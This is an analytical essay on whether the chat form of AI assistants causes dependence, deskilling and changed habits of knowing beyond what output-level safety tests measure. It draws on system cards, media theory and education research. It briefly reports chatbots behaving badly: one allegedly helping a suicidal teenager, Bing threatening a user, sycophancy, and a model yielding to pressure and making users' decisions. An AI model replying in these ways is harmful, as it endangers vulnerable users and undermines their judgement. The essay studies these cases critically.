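# Does the chat form itself cause harm? Dependence, deskilling and changed habits of knowing that tests of AI outputs miss

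## What tests of AI outputs measure, and what they could miss

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are systems trained on very large collections of writing to produce text. More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Before releasing a new model, a developer usually runs safety tests and publishes the results in a system card, a document on the model's behaviour and risks.

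Most of those tests examine what the model writes. Some critics suspect that part of the harm comes from the habit of getting help and information by talking to a machine, and that this harm would occur even if every answer were accurate, courteous and within the rules. Only evidence about users can settle whether they are right. The claim is easy to muddle, so this section first describes what the existing tests do.

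### From prompt to score

An output-level evaluation scores a model's text without measuring how the text affects people. The tester sends the model a set of prompts and records its replies. A grader, often a second language model, judges each reply against a written rule, and the score is the average of those judgments.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a new test for "emotional reliance", meaning replies that break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The company built the test around cases its models were handling badly and used a language model to grade the replies. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507, meaning about half of its replies passed, and the October version scored 0.976. The replies improved greatly, but the test could not show whether users of the October version became any less attached to ChatGPT, because no users took part.

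A test can use a long conversation as its prompt without being interactive. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI typically used very long conversations in which older models had already behaved badly, and tested how the new model continued them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite only the last reply. That reply was then labelled, but nobody responded to it.

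A multi-turn evaluation scores the model's behaviour over a whole conversation, so a person or a program has to play the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a version in which a simulated, deliberately difficult user responds to each of the model's messages, and a grader checks every message the model sends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same design. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 on emotional reliance, against 0.995 for its predecessor, but the drop was not statistically significant. Single-turn and multi-turn results can differ. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

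A test with more turns can still leave out real people. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, had Claude write thirty dialogues of twenty messages each. After each message, they asked a grader five times whether the dialogue so far showed a parasocial relationship (a one-sided attachment, like a viewer's to a television character). When they required all five answers to be positive, the grader flagged all ten dialogues written to show such an attachment and none of the other twenty. When they required only three, it also flagged six of the ten dialogues in which the chatbot was merely sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). The grader did well on this small set, but Claude had made up the users' messages as well as the chatbot's.

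### The chat form and three suspected harms

When people use AI in chat form, they type or speak and get one composed reply each turn, as from a conversation partner. This differs from reading a page, such as an encyclopaedia article, a list of search results or a printed handout.

Turn-taking lets the user object, ask again or push for a different answer, and every reply is an opening for another message. A search engine returns a list of links that may contradict one another, whereas a chatbot usually gives one finished answer, and any comparison of sources happens out of the user's view. Because the input is free text, the user can enter a half-formed question or an entire task ("write this for me"). The chatbot uses human-like wording, such as writing "I", apologising and expressing sympathy, which can produce social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. It is available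 at any hour. Many chatbots also have memory, so they can use details from earlier conversations.

Not all of these features clearly belong to the chat form. Web pages are also always available, so constant availability distinguishes a chatbot from a friend or a tutor more than from a page. Human-like wording is harder to classify because it is part of the text being graded. If an experimenter removes the sympathy from a reply, the grader scores a different text. Anyone who wants to isolate the form has to decide whether such wording counts as form or content, and the result may depend on that decision.

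Critics of the chat form mainly suspect it of three harms. Dependence is reliance on a chatbot that a person finds hard to reduce or that crowds out other people or activities. An example is a man who goes over each bad day at work with a chatbot, no longer calls his brother, and has tried twice to cut down. Deskilling is losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. For example, a manager lets a chatbot draft every difficult email for a year, then can't get past the first line of one when the service is down. The third suspected harm is a change in epistemic habits, which are a person's routines for seeking, checking, comparing and remembering information. For example, a parent who used to read the leaflet and a couple of websites before giving a child a new medicine now asks a chatbot once and acts on the answer.

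The answer about the medicine may well be correct. None of these stories requires a false, rude or manipulative reply, and a grader could pass every message in them. It is also not obvious that each person is worse off on balance. The manager saved many hours, and the man might otherwise have talked to nobody.

### Three gaps in current evaluations

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic criticism of output tests on this point in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. They discuss interaction harms, which develop through repeated exchange and may not be visible in any single reply. They find three gaps in output tests.

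Most current tests look at isolated inputs and outputs. The reviews that Ibrahim and colleagues draw on found few multi-turn safety tests, and most of those imitated attackers trying to get the model to break its rules, not ordinary users. That has begun to change. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) is a benchmark that scores replies to opening messages, but it also includes a set of conversations in which the first violation comes only at a later turn.

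Tests also use a fixed set of prompts to represent every user, although users differ in expertise, age and state of mind, and models adjust their responses to the type of user they infer. Ibrahim and colleagues cite findings that models vary their refusals of dangerous requests with the user's apparent identity, and respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. Memory widens the gap between these tests and real use. A position paper, *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026), argues that audits with static, simulated inputs can fail to capture harms in systems that adapt to each person's history, because the harm changes with that history.

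The tests also measure the model rather than its effect on people. Ibrahim and colleagues treat this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A grader can establish that a reply contains manipulative language, but not whether the language changed anyone's decision, which is a fact about the reader. Likewise, labeling a reply warm doesn't establish whether the warmth fostered an unhealthy dependence.

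For the chat form this last gap matters most, and the usual remedy for static tests does not close it. Ibrahim and colleagues count an evaluation as interactive if it follows a conversation over several turns or if it measures how using the model affects people over time. A simulated user talking to a model for forty turns qualifies under the first half of that definition and still yields nothing except text. (Their own proposals for better tests include measuring people directly.)

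Psychiatrists have made much the same criticism from clinical work. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues write that users can deteriorate without any overtly unsafe text, through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. They add that two users can produce similar language in very different mental states, which limits what anyone can learn from even a long transcript. Theirs is a viewpoint article and Ibrahim and colleagues' is a conceptual one, so neither measures how much harm the tests miss. Some of the most serious cases Morrin and colleagues describe also involve text that a competent grader would have failed. In one, a sixteen-year-old exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot allegedly ended up giving him practical help towards his suicide. That case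 is a strong reason to run longer tests, but weak evidence that conversation does harm when the text itself is safe.

### Harm that builds up and harm that turns up late

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harmful behaviour that a single-turn test can miss. Compositional behaviour looks benign in each reply but has a worrying cumulative effect when repeated over a whole conversation. For example, reassuring an anxious person dozens of times in an evening may feed the anxiety, even if each answer seems kind. Emergent behaviour appears only after several turns. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports emergent behaviour in conversations where a model was supportive at first but ended up making the user's decision as the user pressed for something more definite.

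To catch emergent harm, a tester can keep the same grader and run longer conversations, because a bad reply eventually appears and the grader can fail it. In compositional harm no single reply is bad, so the grader has to judge the pattern. Someone also has to decide how much reassurance is too much, which is hard without knowing how it affects people. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends this idea from one conversation to months of use, in which repeated reassurance and small recurring biases may weaken a person's independent judgement without any clearly harmful event. The paper proposes this as a mechanism to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful.

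The chat form itself might also cause harm when every reply is good. A pupil could get two hundred correct, patient answers to her homework questions and still learn less than she would have from a book. No single reply would be bad, and arguably the overall pattern wouldn't be either, so the transcript wouldn't show the harm.

### The causal question

Some notation makes this precise. Let Y(f, c) be a user's outcome when content c reaches that user in form f. The outcome could be an exam mark, hours spent with friends or a score on a dependence questionnaire. Nobody can observe the same person both ways at once, so researchers compare averages over groups, ideally groups formed at random, and E[ ] stands for such an average. Three quantities need separate names:

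- the form effect, E[Y(chat, c) − Y(page, c)]: the same content, as a chat and as a page;
- the content effect, E[Y(chat, c1) − Y(chat, c0)]: the same form, with different things written in it;
- the access effect, E[Y(chat, c) − Y(none)]: having an AI assistant against not having one, whatever the cause of the difference.

Y(none) depends on what people do without the assistant, which may be reading a textbook, asking a colleague or giving up.

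An output-level score, S(c), depends only on the text. If the same text appears in a chat and on a page, the difference in score is S(c) − S(c) = 0, however much Y(chat, c) and Y(page, c) differ. A more accurate grader does not help, because any correction to S(c) applies equally to both forms. The score can detect a content effect if it gives c1 and c0 different marks and those marks track what happens to users. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a text score can serve as a proxy for human impact once experiments on people have validated the link, but the knowledge about people then comes from those experiments.

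In this example, which uses invented numbers, pupils revise mathematics for a week and then sit a test out of 100 with no aids. Some get solutions with every step explained (c1), and others get only correct answers (c0). Each kind comes either as a chat or as a printed page. A grader rates the text out of ten for how well it explains. Pupils who get neither chat nor page average 60 on the test.

| Content (all figures invented) | Mark after chat | Mark after page | Text score S(c) |
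|---|---|---|---|
| c1, explained steps | 62 | 70 | 9 |
| c0, bare answers | 52 | 57 | 4 |

The content effect in the chat is 62 − 52 = +10, and the text score also rises, from 4 to 9. The form effect for the explained steps is 62 − 70 = −8, but the text score is 9 in both forms. The form effect for the bare answers is −5, so the form effect can vary with the content.

The access effect for the explained steps is 62 − 60 = +2. A school that compared pupils with and without the chatbot would find this small gain and have no reason to look for the eight-point loss, which appears only when the chat is compared with the same content on a page. The access effect is the sum of the form effect (−8) and the effect of reading that content on a page compared with having nothing (70 − 60 = +10). With bare answers, the access effect is 52 − 60 = −8. The chat form accounts for five of those lost points,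 and pupils would lose the other three with a printed answer key too. So a study that finds chatbot users doing worse than non-users does not by itself show that the chat form is harmful.

### When the form changes the words

The notation treats c as something an experimenter can hold still. In a live chat it does not hold still, since the user's questions shape the replies and the replies shape the next questions. Write C(chat) for the words that a person ends up reading in a live chat and C(page) for the words on the page that the same person would have read instead. The difference between the two experiences is then E[Y(chat, C(chat)) − Y(page, C(page))], and it splits into two parts:

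- E[Y(chat, C(chat)) − Y(page, C(chat))], the form effect proper, at the words the chat produced;
- E[Y(page, C(chat)) − Y(page, C(page))], the part that runs through changed content.

The conversations in *ImpactBench* where the user presses and the model gives way belong largely to the second part, because turn-taking let the user press and the pressing changed what the model wrote. A multi-turn evaluation can detect this to the extent that its simulated users press as real users do, but it cannot detect the first part, for the reason given earlier.

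The parts of the chat form are hard to separate in an experiment. A researcher can print one person's chat transcript and give it to someone else as a page, but its answers were written for the first person's questions. Or the researcher can script the chat so that its words match a page exactly, but then the user can't steer it, and steering may be much of what distinguishes a chat from a page. A null result from a scripted chat is therefore better evidence about the layout and turn-by-turn delivery than about the live product.

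The split also affects what a developer could do about a harm. Training can make a model less willing to give in under pressure, and a score based on its text would show the improvement. But if pupils learn less from a chat than from a page with identical words, the developer has to change how people use the product. OpenAI already does a little of this. ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after extended use, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. Someone would have to track the teenagers over time to find out whether the breaks help.

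## The media-ecology argument that the form does the work

Long before chatbots, people suspected that a medium changes people and societies apart from the messages it carries. Media ecology is the school of thought that studies these changes. Its main authors wrote about clay tablets, alphabets, railways and television. Critics of the chat form now borrow from them, often only a slogan, so it helps to know what each author thought the medium did to people and how. Their proposed mechanisms differ a good deal, and a couple imply that a chat should be better for people than a page.

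### Plato on writing and memory

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers his invention, writing, to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will have the opposite effect, because people who rely on marks outside themselves will stop practising their memory and lose it. He adds that they will read a great deal without a teacher and think themselves wise when they only appear to be.

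Thamus describes people losing abilities they stop using and misjudging what they know. Even a library of true books would cause both problems. Both also apply fairly easily to chatbots. The manager who could no longer start a difficult email, for example, had lost an ability through disuse.

Socrates also makes a complaint about writing that does not apply to chatbots. Written words look intelligent, he says, but anyone who questions them gets the same words back, and they cannot defend themselves or choose whom to address. A chatbot takes follow-up questions and adjusts its answers to the person asking, so it does better than a page on this point. Plato might still have disliked it, because Socrates prefers speech that comes from someone who knows the subject and leaves the knowledge in the learner's own mind. By that standard, the learner should be able to defend the point alone after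 a good chat.

### Innis and McLuhan

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis (1949), in *The Bias of Communication*, starts from the physical properties of a medium. Stone is heavy and lasts, so it carries knowledge well across time but badly across distance, while papyrus is light and carries knowledge well across distance. A society that relies on one medium becomes good at what that medium makes easy, such as religious continuity or the administration of a large territory, and neglects the rest. Innis also describes "monopolies of knowledge". When a script is hard to learn, the few who master it control what everyone else can know, and they resist simpler alternatives.

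This mechanism works on empires over centuries. Applied to chatbots, it would mainly concern the few companies whose models write the answers, and would have little to do with an individual user's memory or judgement. An experiment that gave some people a chat and others a page would not test it.

The Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan wrote in *Understanding Media* (1964) that "the medium is the message". By "message" he means the change of scale, pace or pattern that a technology brings into human affairs. The railway created new kinds of cities and work whatever freight it carried, and electric light changed how people live whether it was used for brain surgery or night baseball. McLuhan argues that content mostly distracts people from these effects, like the meat a burglar brings for the watchdog. In his view, the medium alters "sense ratios", the balance among the senses through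 which people perceive the world, without first changing their opinions.

McLuhan does not explain how anyone would measure a sense ratio, and it is hard to think of a result he would have accepted as evidence against him. Wilbur Schramm found places that television had not reached and ran tests there on vocabulary, viewing time and preferences. McLuhan scornfully dismisses this as a study of content, which therefore had nothing to report. But a vocabulary test measures the child rather than the programme, and comparing places with and without television is a sensible way to look for the kind of effect McLuhan had in mind.

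His claim has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the form effect is not zero. In the strong version, form matters more than content:

|E[Y(chat, c) − Y(page, c)]| > |E[Y(chat, c1) − Y(chat, c0)]|

The strong version is neither true nor false until someone specifies which contents to compare. An experimenter can make the right-hand side as large as she likes by choosing a terrible c0, such as replies that encourage a suicidal teenager to act. Critics of the chat form only need to show that the form has a harmful effect big enough to care about.

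McLuhan also sorts media into "hot" ones, which supply so much detail that the audience has little to add, and "cool" ones, which require people to fill in the rest. He counts a book as hotter than a dialogue. By that reasoning, a chat should demand more participation than a book, which makes it harder to cite him against chatbots.

### Ong and Postman

Walter Ong, an American Jesuit and literary scholar, gives the most detailed mechanism. Ong (1986) points out in *Writing Is a Technology That Restructures Thought* that a spoken word disappears as soon as it is said. People without writing therefore store knowledge in forms that are easy to remember, such as proverbs, stories and stock phrases, and keep repeating them. This takes so much effort that it leaves little room for experiment. Once a claim is written down, a reader can examine it long after its author has gone. Written words also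 lack the gestures and setting that help fix meaning in speech, so writers need more exact words. Eventually people can judge whether an argument is sound separately from whether it moves an audience.

Ong calls this separating the known from the knower, and thinks it is probably the most fundamental value of writing. He regards the change as alienating but a gain overall. *Memory, Writing, Alienation* (2011), a post about his work on the blog The Frailest Thing, describes a trade in which writing takes over part of a person's memory and people no longer have to spend their energy preserving what their ancestors knew.

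Jasmine Sun (2025) argues in *Talk Is Cheap* that if separation is the benefit of writing, a chatbot may partly undo it. The reader of a textbook can weigh a claim apart from whoever wrote it, but a chatbot user hears the claim from something that has adapted to his vocabulary and wishes, and its authority grows with the relationship. She compares Claude to a village elder. Her main example is a twenty-year-old engineer who wanted to build a nuclear fusor at home. Over many hours he gave Claude emails, parts lists and sections of books, and asked increasingly specific questions, until it helped him.

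In that story, though, the user wins over the machine, and the change is in the content of the replies. Typed chat is also still writing. The engineer could scroll up, copy an answer and check it against a manual, which nobody could do with an elder's speech. Ong's account of speech fits spoken chat better than typed chat.

In his 1998 talk *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, the American critic Neil Postman gives a more usable version of McLuhan's slogan. He argues that every technology has a "prejudice", meaning that it makes some uses of the mind easy and rewarding, and people come to value those. In a society without writing, people admire a man who knows three thousand proverbs, but in one where everybody writes, they think learning so many is a waste of time.

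Institutions then adjust too. In Postman's example, the standardised test changed what Americans meant by learning, and schools rearranged the curriculum around it. Similarly, if teachers stopped setting essays because a chatbot can write them, even pupils who never used a chatbot would lose the writing practice. Postman calls such change ecological and compares it to a drop of red dye that colours a whole beaker of water.

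### ELIZA, robot seals and the prompt box

In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, usually called the first chatbot. It imitated a style of psychotherapy in which the therapist repeats the patient's statements back, often as questions. The Convivial Society's *The Prompt Box is a Minefield*, an essay by the technology critic L. M. Sacasas, recounts that some professionals thought ELIZA could replace a therapist, though Weizenbaum was clear that it wasn't one, and that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Weizenbaum concluded that very brief use of a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

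ELIZA is the best historical case for a form effect because the program contributed so little. It had no knowledge to offer and mostly returned what people had typed. If users became attached anyway, much of that attachment must have come from being answered. But Weizenbaum was reporting reactions that had startled him, and he didn't compare them with those of a second group given the same sentences on paper. ELIZA's therapist-like wording could also explain some of the attachment, and a program that answered in impersonal, bureaucratic language might not have affected anyone.

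Sacasas doubts that "delusional" is the right word. He thinks lonely people find it hard to resist the illusion that someone is listening to them with care. If he is right, the harm depends on the user's situation as well as on the machine, and people with less company should become more attached. His evidence comes from the companion app Replika. When the company suspended erotic exchanges after a legal challenge in Italy, one user compared it to losing a best friend, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. The distress looks real, but forum posts cannot show how common it was, or whether the chat form contributed more to it than the erotic and affectionate content of Replika's messages.

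His other fear, that a chatbot could reinforce the darkest thoughts of someone in a fragile state, is mostly about content. So are his examples of Microsoft's Bing chatbot declaring its love for a journalist and threatening another user, replies that a competent grader would have failed.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, has long studied what happens when people confide in machines. A reader's comment under the essay in The Convivial Society recalls a case from her book *Reclaiming Conversation*, in which nursing homes gave lonely residents robot baby seals to cuddle and talk to. Turkle was horrified, but others around her thought it was wonderful. Much of that disagreement is about what would have happened without the seal, which is Y(none) in the notation used earlier. The seal is a poor substitute for a visitor, but it may comfort a resident who would otherwise have sat alone. The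 seal also doesn't speak in sentences, so people can evidently confide in a machine that does not chat.

Cahn and Schneier (2024), in *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots*, worry that habits people form with chatbots will spread to how they talk to each other. They noticed that they had begun typing "please" to ChatGPT, a word neither had ever said to a computer. They imagine that people may start treating software as human, or may get used to giving blunt, precise orders and start talking that way to each other. The second outcome depends on early chatbots' need for exact instructions, but newer models handle vague, chatty requests well.

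### The chatbot as a design choice

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument about current products. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the chatbot is not a neutral interface, and that its design choices lead through a chain of effects to lost skills, lost jobs and environmental damage. For individual users, they argue that chatbots give a single answer, hide the choices behind it and take little effort to ask, which creates an illusion of authority that weakens users' judgement.

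A chatbot usually gives a single answer, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this steers people towards popular views. They cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, who asked models from several different families for a metaphor about time. Every model gave one of the same two answers. That finding is about what the models write, and a button in a word processor that ran the same model would steer people just as much. Google already puts an AI-written overview above its search results without any conversation.

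The user also can't see which views the model left out or how it reached its answer. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this opacity to the model, not the interface, so it would also affect AI that does not chat. They think the chat form makes users reluctant to disagree, because the exchange looks like cooperative question and answer and contradicting the other party feels out of place. They add that replies often end by suggesting what to ask next, which moves the user along. The argument is plausible, but a page of text gives the reader no way to object at all. Ghosh and colleagues reply that objecting to a chatbot takes skill and may change little. They also complain that chatbots are sycophantic, which is hard to reconcile with their being slow to change an answer.

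The low effort of asking a chatbot matters because earlier tools made users do part of the thinking. A spreadsheet requires people to write their assumptions down as formulas, a programming language requires them to state exactly what they want, and a list of search results leaves them to compare the sources. With a chatbot, they can type a vague request and get the finished product. Ghosh and colleagues cite work linking this to "metacognitive laziness", meaning that people stop keeping track of their own thinking. This is the same as Thamus's argument from disuse, and it applies to any tool that does the whole job. But the chat form may widen the effect, since a free-text box accepts requests for tasks that have no dedicated software feature.

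The illusion of authority is the part of the argument most clearly specific to chat. People assume that a conversation partner is cooperative and competent, and the argument is that they extend this assumption to software even when they know it is software. Part of this has experimental support, since studies following Nass, Steuer and Tauber's *Computers Are Social Actors* have found since the 1990s that people apply social norms to computers. The step from applying social norms to believing the computer is an inference, because someone can thank a machine and still doubt what it said.

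The last link is the claim that people who keep receiving finished answers "may gradually lose" both the skill and the motivation to work things out. The cited support is mixed. It includes a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, an experiment on essay writing with ChatGPT, and a study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. The colonoscopy software helps doctors spot growths on a screen and does not converse, so any loss of skill among those doctors would support the general worry about AI but weaken the case against the chat form in particular.

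Ghosh and colleagues come close to conceding this in an appendix, where they rate how strongly each kind of system is associated with each harm. They associate skill loss strongly with AI in general and with language models of any kind, but only partly with chatbots as such. They consider relational harms, such as treating a machine as a companion, largely inapplicable to AI in general and to task-specific tools. They associate these harms partly with language models and with chatbots, and strongly only with systems that combine the two. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that the chat form is more likely to cause dependence than deskilling.

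The rest of the chain concerns employers who push staff to use AI and investors who fund more of it. Such pressure could just as well build up around AI without a chat window. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects on thinking, relationships and expertise still need study, and that conversation suits some people, including some disabled users and language learners. They oppose making conversation the default for everything. They want more sliders, editable canvases and structured queries, which an experiment could compare with chat.

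### How far the history of media carries over

The historical cases make it reasonable to look for form effects, since writing very likely changed what people bother to memorise. But each case is a single history with no control group, and many things changed together. Ong warns against attributing every change to writing, which itself had social causes and first developed in cities, where people needed to record who owned what. In Innis's account of Egypt, royal authority declined at about the time papyrus was displacing stone, but also at about the time priests discovered the solar year. He claims only that a medium will "to some extent" determine the character of knowledge.

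Media ecologists also tend to write about media that changed a great deal, such as the alphabet, print and television, and not about lesser ones such as the fax machine. A new medium chosen at random would probably change less. Cahn and Schneier allow that language models may prove to be little more than the next word processor. The move from page to typed chat is also smaller than the move from speech to writing, because writing made words last and they last in a typed chat too.

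The history of media theory does not even settle whether chat is better or worse than the page. Plato's complaint that a text cannot answer questions favours chat, as does McLuhan's ranking of dialogue above books for participation, but Ong's argument about distance favours the page. Choosing between them requires evidence about chatbots.

Defenders of new technology also argue badly from history when they reply that people said the same about writing. People did say it, and they said it about print too. Ong quotes Hieronimo Squarciafico, who promoted the printing of the Latin classics yet complained in 1477 that an abundance of books makes men less studious. But Thamus was probably right that people who can write things down memorise less. Literate societies accepted that loss because they gained more in return and could still consult the book when they needed it.

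Whether the same trade-off is worthwhile for chatbots depends on which ability people lose. Forgetting how to do long division matters little if a calculator is always at hand. Losing the ability to tell a good draft from a bad one is more serious, because people need it to use the chatbot well.

### Predictions that could fail

The argument is worth testing only if some possible result would count against it. The predictions below follow from the mechanisms above, although the writers who proposed those mechanisms mostly did not state them as testable predictions. In the first four, both groups see the same accurate and polite text.

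| Prediction | Whose mechanism | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People believe statements more in a chat than on a page | Ghosh and colleagues | Equal or lower belief in the chat |
| People check sources less after a chat | Ghosh and colleagues | Page readers check just as rarely |
| People do worse alone after practising with a chat | Plato's Thamus, on disuse | Equal scores after practising with the page |
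| Chat users overrate their own knowledge more | Plato's Thamus, on false wisdom | An equal gap between expected and actual scores |
| A spoken chat is more convincing than a typed one | Ong, as Jasmine Sun applies him | No difference, or the reverse |
| Even plainly worded chats create attachment, most of all in lonely people | Weizenbaum and The Convivial Society | Attachment only where the wording is warm, or no link with loneliness |
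| Regular chatbot users become curter with other people | Cahn and Schneier | No change, or more politeness |

Experimenters have since tested some of these, beginning with belief. The table oversimplifies a few of them. Greater belief does harm only if it extends to falsehoods. The useful measure is discernment, the gap between how credible a person finds true statements and false ones. In an invented example, people who read a page rate true statements at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 40, a gap of 30. If chat users give ratings of 80 and 50, they believe more of everything but discern just as well. If they give 75 and 55, the gap has shrunk to 20, and the chat has made them worse at telling true statements from false ones.

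Checking less is also not harmful in itself. Someone who has found a source right ninety-nine times in a hundred would waste her time by verifying every answer. It would be harmful if she didn't check more often when a mistake would be serious, as with a child's medicine, or if she stopped checking other sources too.

The prediction about curtness is the weakest, because Cahn and Schneier also describe a future in which people extend their courtesy to machines. Unless someone specifies in advance which change the theory predicts, almost any change in manners will seem to confirm it.

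Postman's claim about the dye is harder to test, because it concerns what happens to everyone as chatbot use spreads, including the pupil who never opens a chatbot but whose teacher has stopped setting essays. Let s be the share of people in a society who use chatbots, and let Y(f, c, s) be a person's outcome. An experiment run today estimates E[Y(chat, c, s) − Y(page, c, s)], with s the same for both groups. If a rise in s has harmed both groups equally, the experiment won't detect the loss. To detect it, researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns that adopted chatbots at different times, much as Schramm did with television.

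## Arguments that the method, the content or the user matters more

Education researchers were arguing about the effects of media long before chatbots. In 1983 Richard Clark reviewed experiments that compared lessons in different media and, contrary to McLuhan, concluded that no medium improves learning by itself. He wrote that a medium delivers teaching and affects achievement no more than a grocery truck affects nutrition. If he is right, critics of the chat form are blaming the medium for the effects of what it delivers.

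### Clark's replaceability test

Suppose a school gives one class a new computer course and another its usual lessons, and the computer class learns more. The new course probably also included more practice and faster feedback, and somebody may have spent months designing it. Clark thinks such differences explain the gains that researchers had credited to media. The experiments were confounded, meaning two things changed at once and nobody could tell which mattered.

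Clark (1994), in *Media Will Never Influence Learning*, proposes a "replaceability test" for any medium, or feature of a medium, that seems to have helped someone learn. The test is whether a different medium or feature would have produced the same gain for the same learner and task. If so, Clark concludes that something common to both caused the gain, and that the school should buy the cheaper one. For instance, a film can zoom in on a detail, but many other ways of directing a pupil's attention are equally effective, so zooming itself can't be what matters. He challenges his critics to find a single medium or feature that nothing else could replace.

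The inference is somewhat hasty, because equal results can have different causes. For example, one pupil can fail an exam because she did no work, and another because she had flu. The question is still worth asking about chat.

Applying it means looking for something that isn't a chat and does the same harm. A pupil who gets finished solutions from a chatbot may learn little, but a printed answer key or an uncle who did her homework by post might be just as bad for her. The method is the same in all three cases, since somebody else does the work. Clark would expect the form effect, E[Y(chat, C(chat)) − Y(page, C(chat))], to be zero once an experimenter had matched both the words and what the pupil has to do with them.

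Research on ChatGPT in schools has mostly repeated the mistake he described. Deng and colleagues pooled 62 experiments and reported a large average benefit, 0.70 standard deviations. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, re-examined the 63 comparisons in those experiments and found only 11 in which the ChatGPT group and the control group had comparable teaching methods. In 19 the methods differed, and in 18 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group, which might have received feedback that the control group did not. The other 33 were described too vaguely to judge. In seven comparisons, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT in the final test.

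The ChatGPT group did better on a proper test of learning in 27 comparisons, but only one of these clearly matched the groups on teaching method, study time and practice with the test. Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, had already called the reported benefit "an effect in search of a cause". Studies that find harm can be confounded in the same way, for example by comparing a chatbot that gives answers with a class that gets guided practice.

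Lawson and colleagues also planned to check whether both groups received the same content, but dropped the check because ChatGPT's answers depend on what each student asks. So even a comparison that passed all their other checks would not isolate the effect of the chat form. The 14 trials surveyed in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) would not isolate it either, because they all compare AI with no AI and so estimate the effect of having access to AI.

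Researchers can also test the chat form by replacing the chatbot with a human helper. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment that randomly gave learners ChatGPT, a human expert or checklist tools, and suggests that ChatGPT may encourage dependence and make learners less inclined to manage their own learning. People can converse with a human expert too, so if a harm appears with ChatGPT but not with the expert, conversation alone can't explain it. The likelier causes are what ChatGPT wrote and how readily it did the work.

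### Kozma's reply

Robert Kozma accepts that the old experiments were confounded but thinks Clark drew the wrong lesson. In *Will Media Influence Learning?* (1994), he restates his 1991 view that a medium's capabilities make some teaching methods possible. He would not try to separate method from medium: "If media are going to influence learning, method must be confounded with medium."

Kozma's best example is ThinkerTools, a program that teaches Newton's mechanics. Pupils used a joystick to push a dot around the screen. It moved as an object would without friction, leaving a trail that showed its speed. Forty-two sixth-graders used the program in daily lessons for two months. On questions about forces in real situations, they did better than high-school students who were about six years older and had just spent two and a half months studying the subject with a textbook. Kozma thinks the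 moving dot gave beginners a picture of motion that experts can form in their heads.

The pupils also made predictions, argued in groups about which laws fitted their results and tested those laws on real objects. Kozma agrees that all this helped. Clark could add that pucks on an air-hockey table might have replaced the dot.

Kozma's other example, the Jasper Woodbury project, counts against his view because the experiment changed the teaching method and kept the medium the same. Both groups of pupils watched a video about a man deciding whether he could get a newly bought boat home before dark. One group solved the problems within the story, while the other practised similar sums as ordinary word problems. On a new video story, the first group averaged 58% and the second 29%. Kozma himself asks for studies that give pupils the same story as text and as video.

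He is more convincing about chat than about video. A pupil can ask a chatbot for a finished essay, which no page would have given her, so the form can affect her by changing the content. Clark's argument doesn't cover this effect, because he compares media only after matching the methods. A school deciding whether to buy chatbots can't match them, because its pupils will choose their own method at home. *Cognitive efficiency* (1997) accepts Clark's main points but argues that some media let people learn the same thing with less mental effort, though that reduced effort may be what worries a teacher.

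Kozma also objects that Clark looks for necessary conditions, those without which learning can't happen. Drawing on the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, he argues that people need to know what is necessary for something when they want to eliminate it, as with a disease, but what is sufficient for it when they want to produce it. This is a fair objection, since teachers want to produce learning. But critics of the chat form want to eliminate a harm, so by Kozma's own reasoning Clark's test suits them. If an answer key harms a pupil as much as a chatbot does, replacing the chatbot with the key will not help her.

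### Harm that training might remove

Another possible cause is the model's behaviour. Developers can train a model to flatter less, and to stop claiming to have feelings or coaxing people to keep talking. If those behaviours cause the harm, such training would remove it without abandoning the chat format, and better tests of the model's outputs would confirm the improvement.

There are good reasons to hold this view. The most alarming cases reported so far, such as the suicidal teenager's, involve chatbot replies that a grader would have failed. Developers can also change such replies quickly, as OpenAI did with those involving emotional reliance between August and October 2025. Retraining a model affects every user, including the many who don't read advice about healthy chatbot use.

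The same approach could extend to learning. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models ask students how confident they are in an answer, display sources, and offer study modes that give hints or partial solutions. These measures would change the content of the conversation but keep the chat form. The paper argues for them on conceptual grounds and doesn't test them, and a student facing a deadline can presumably switch study mode off.

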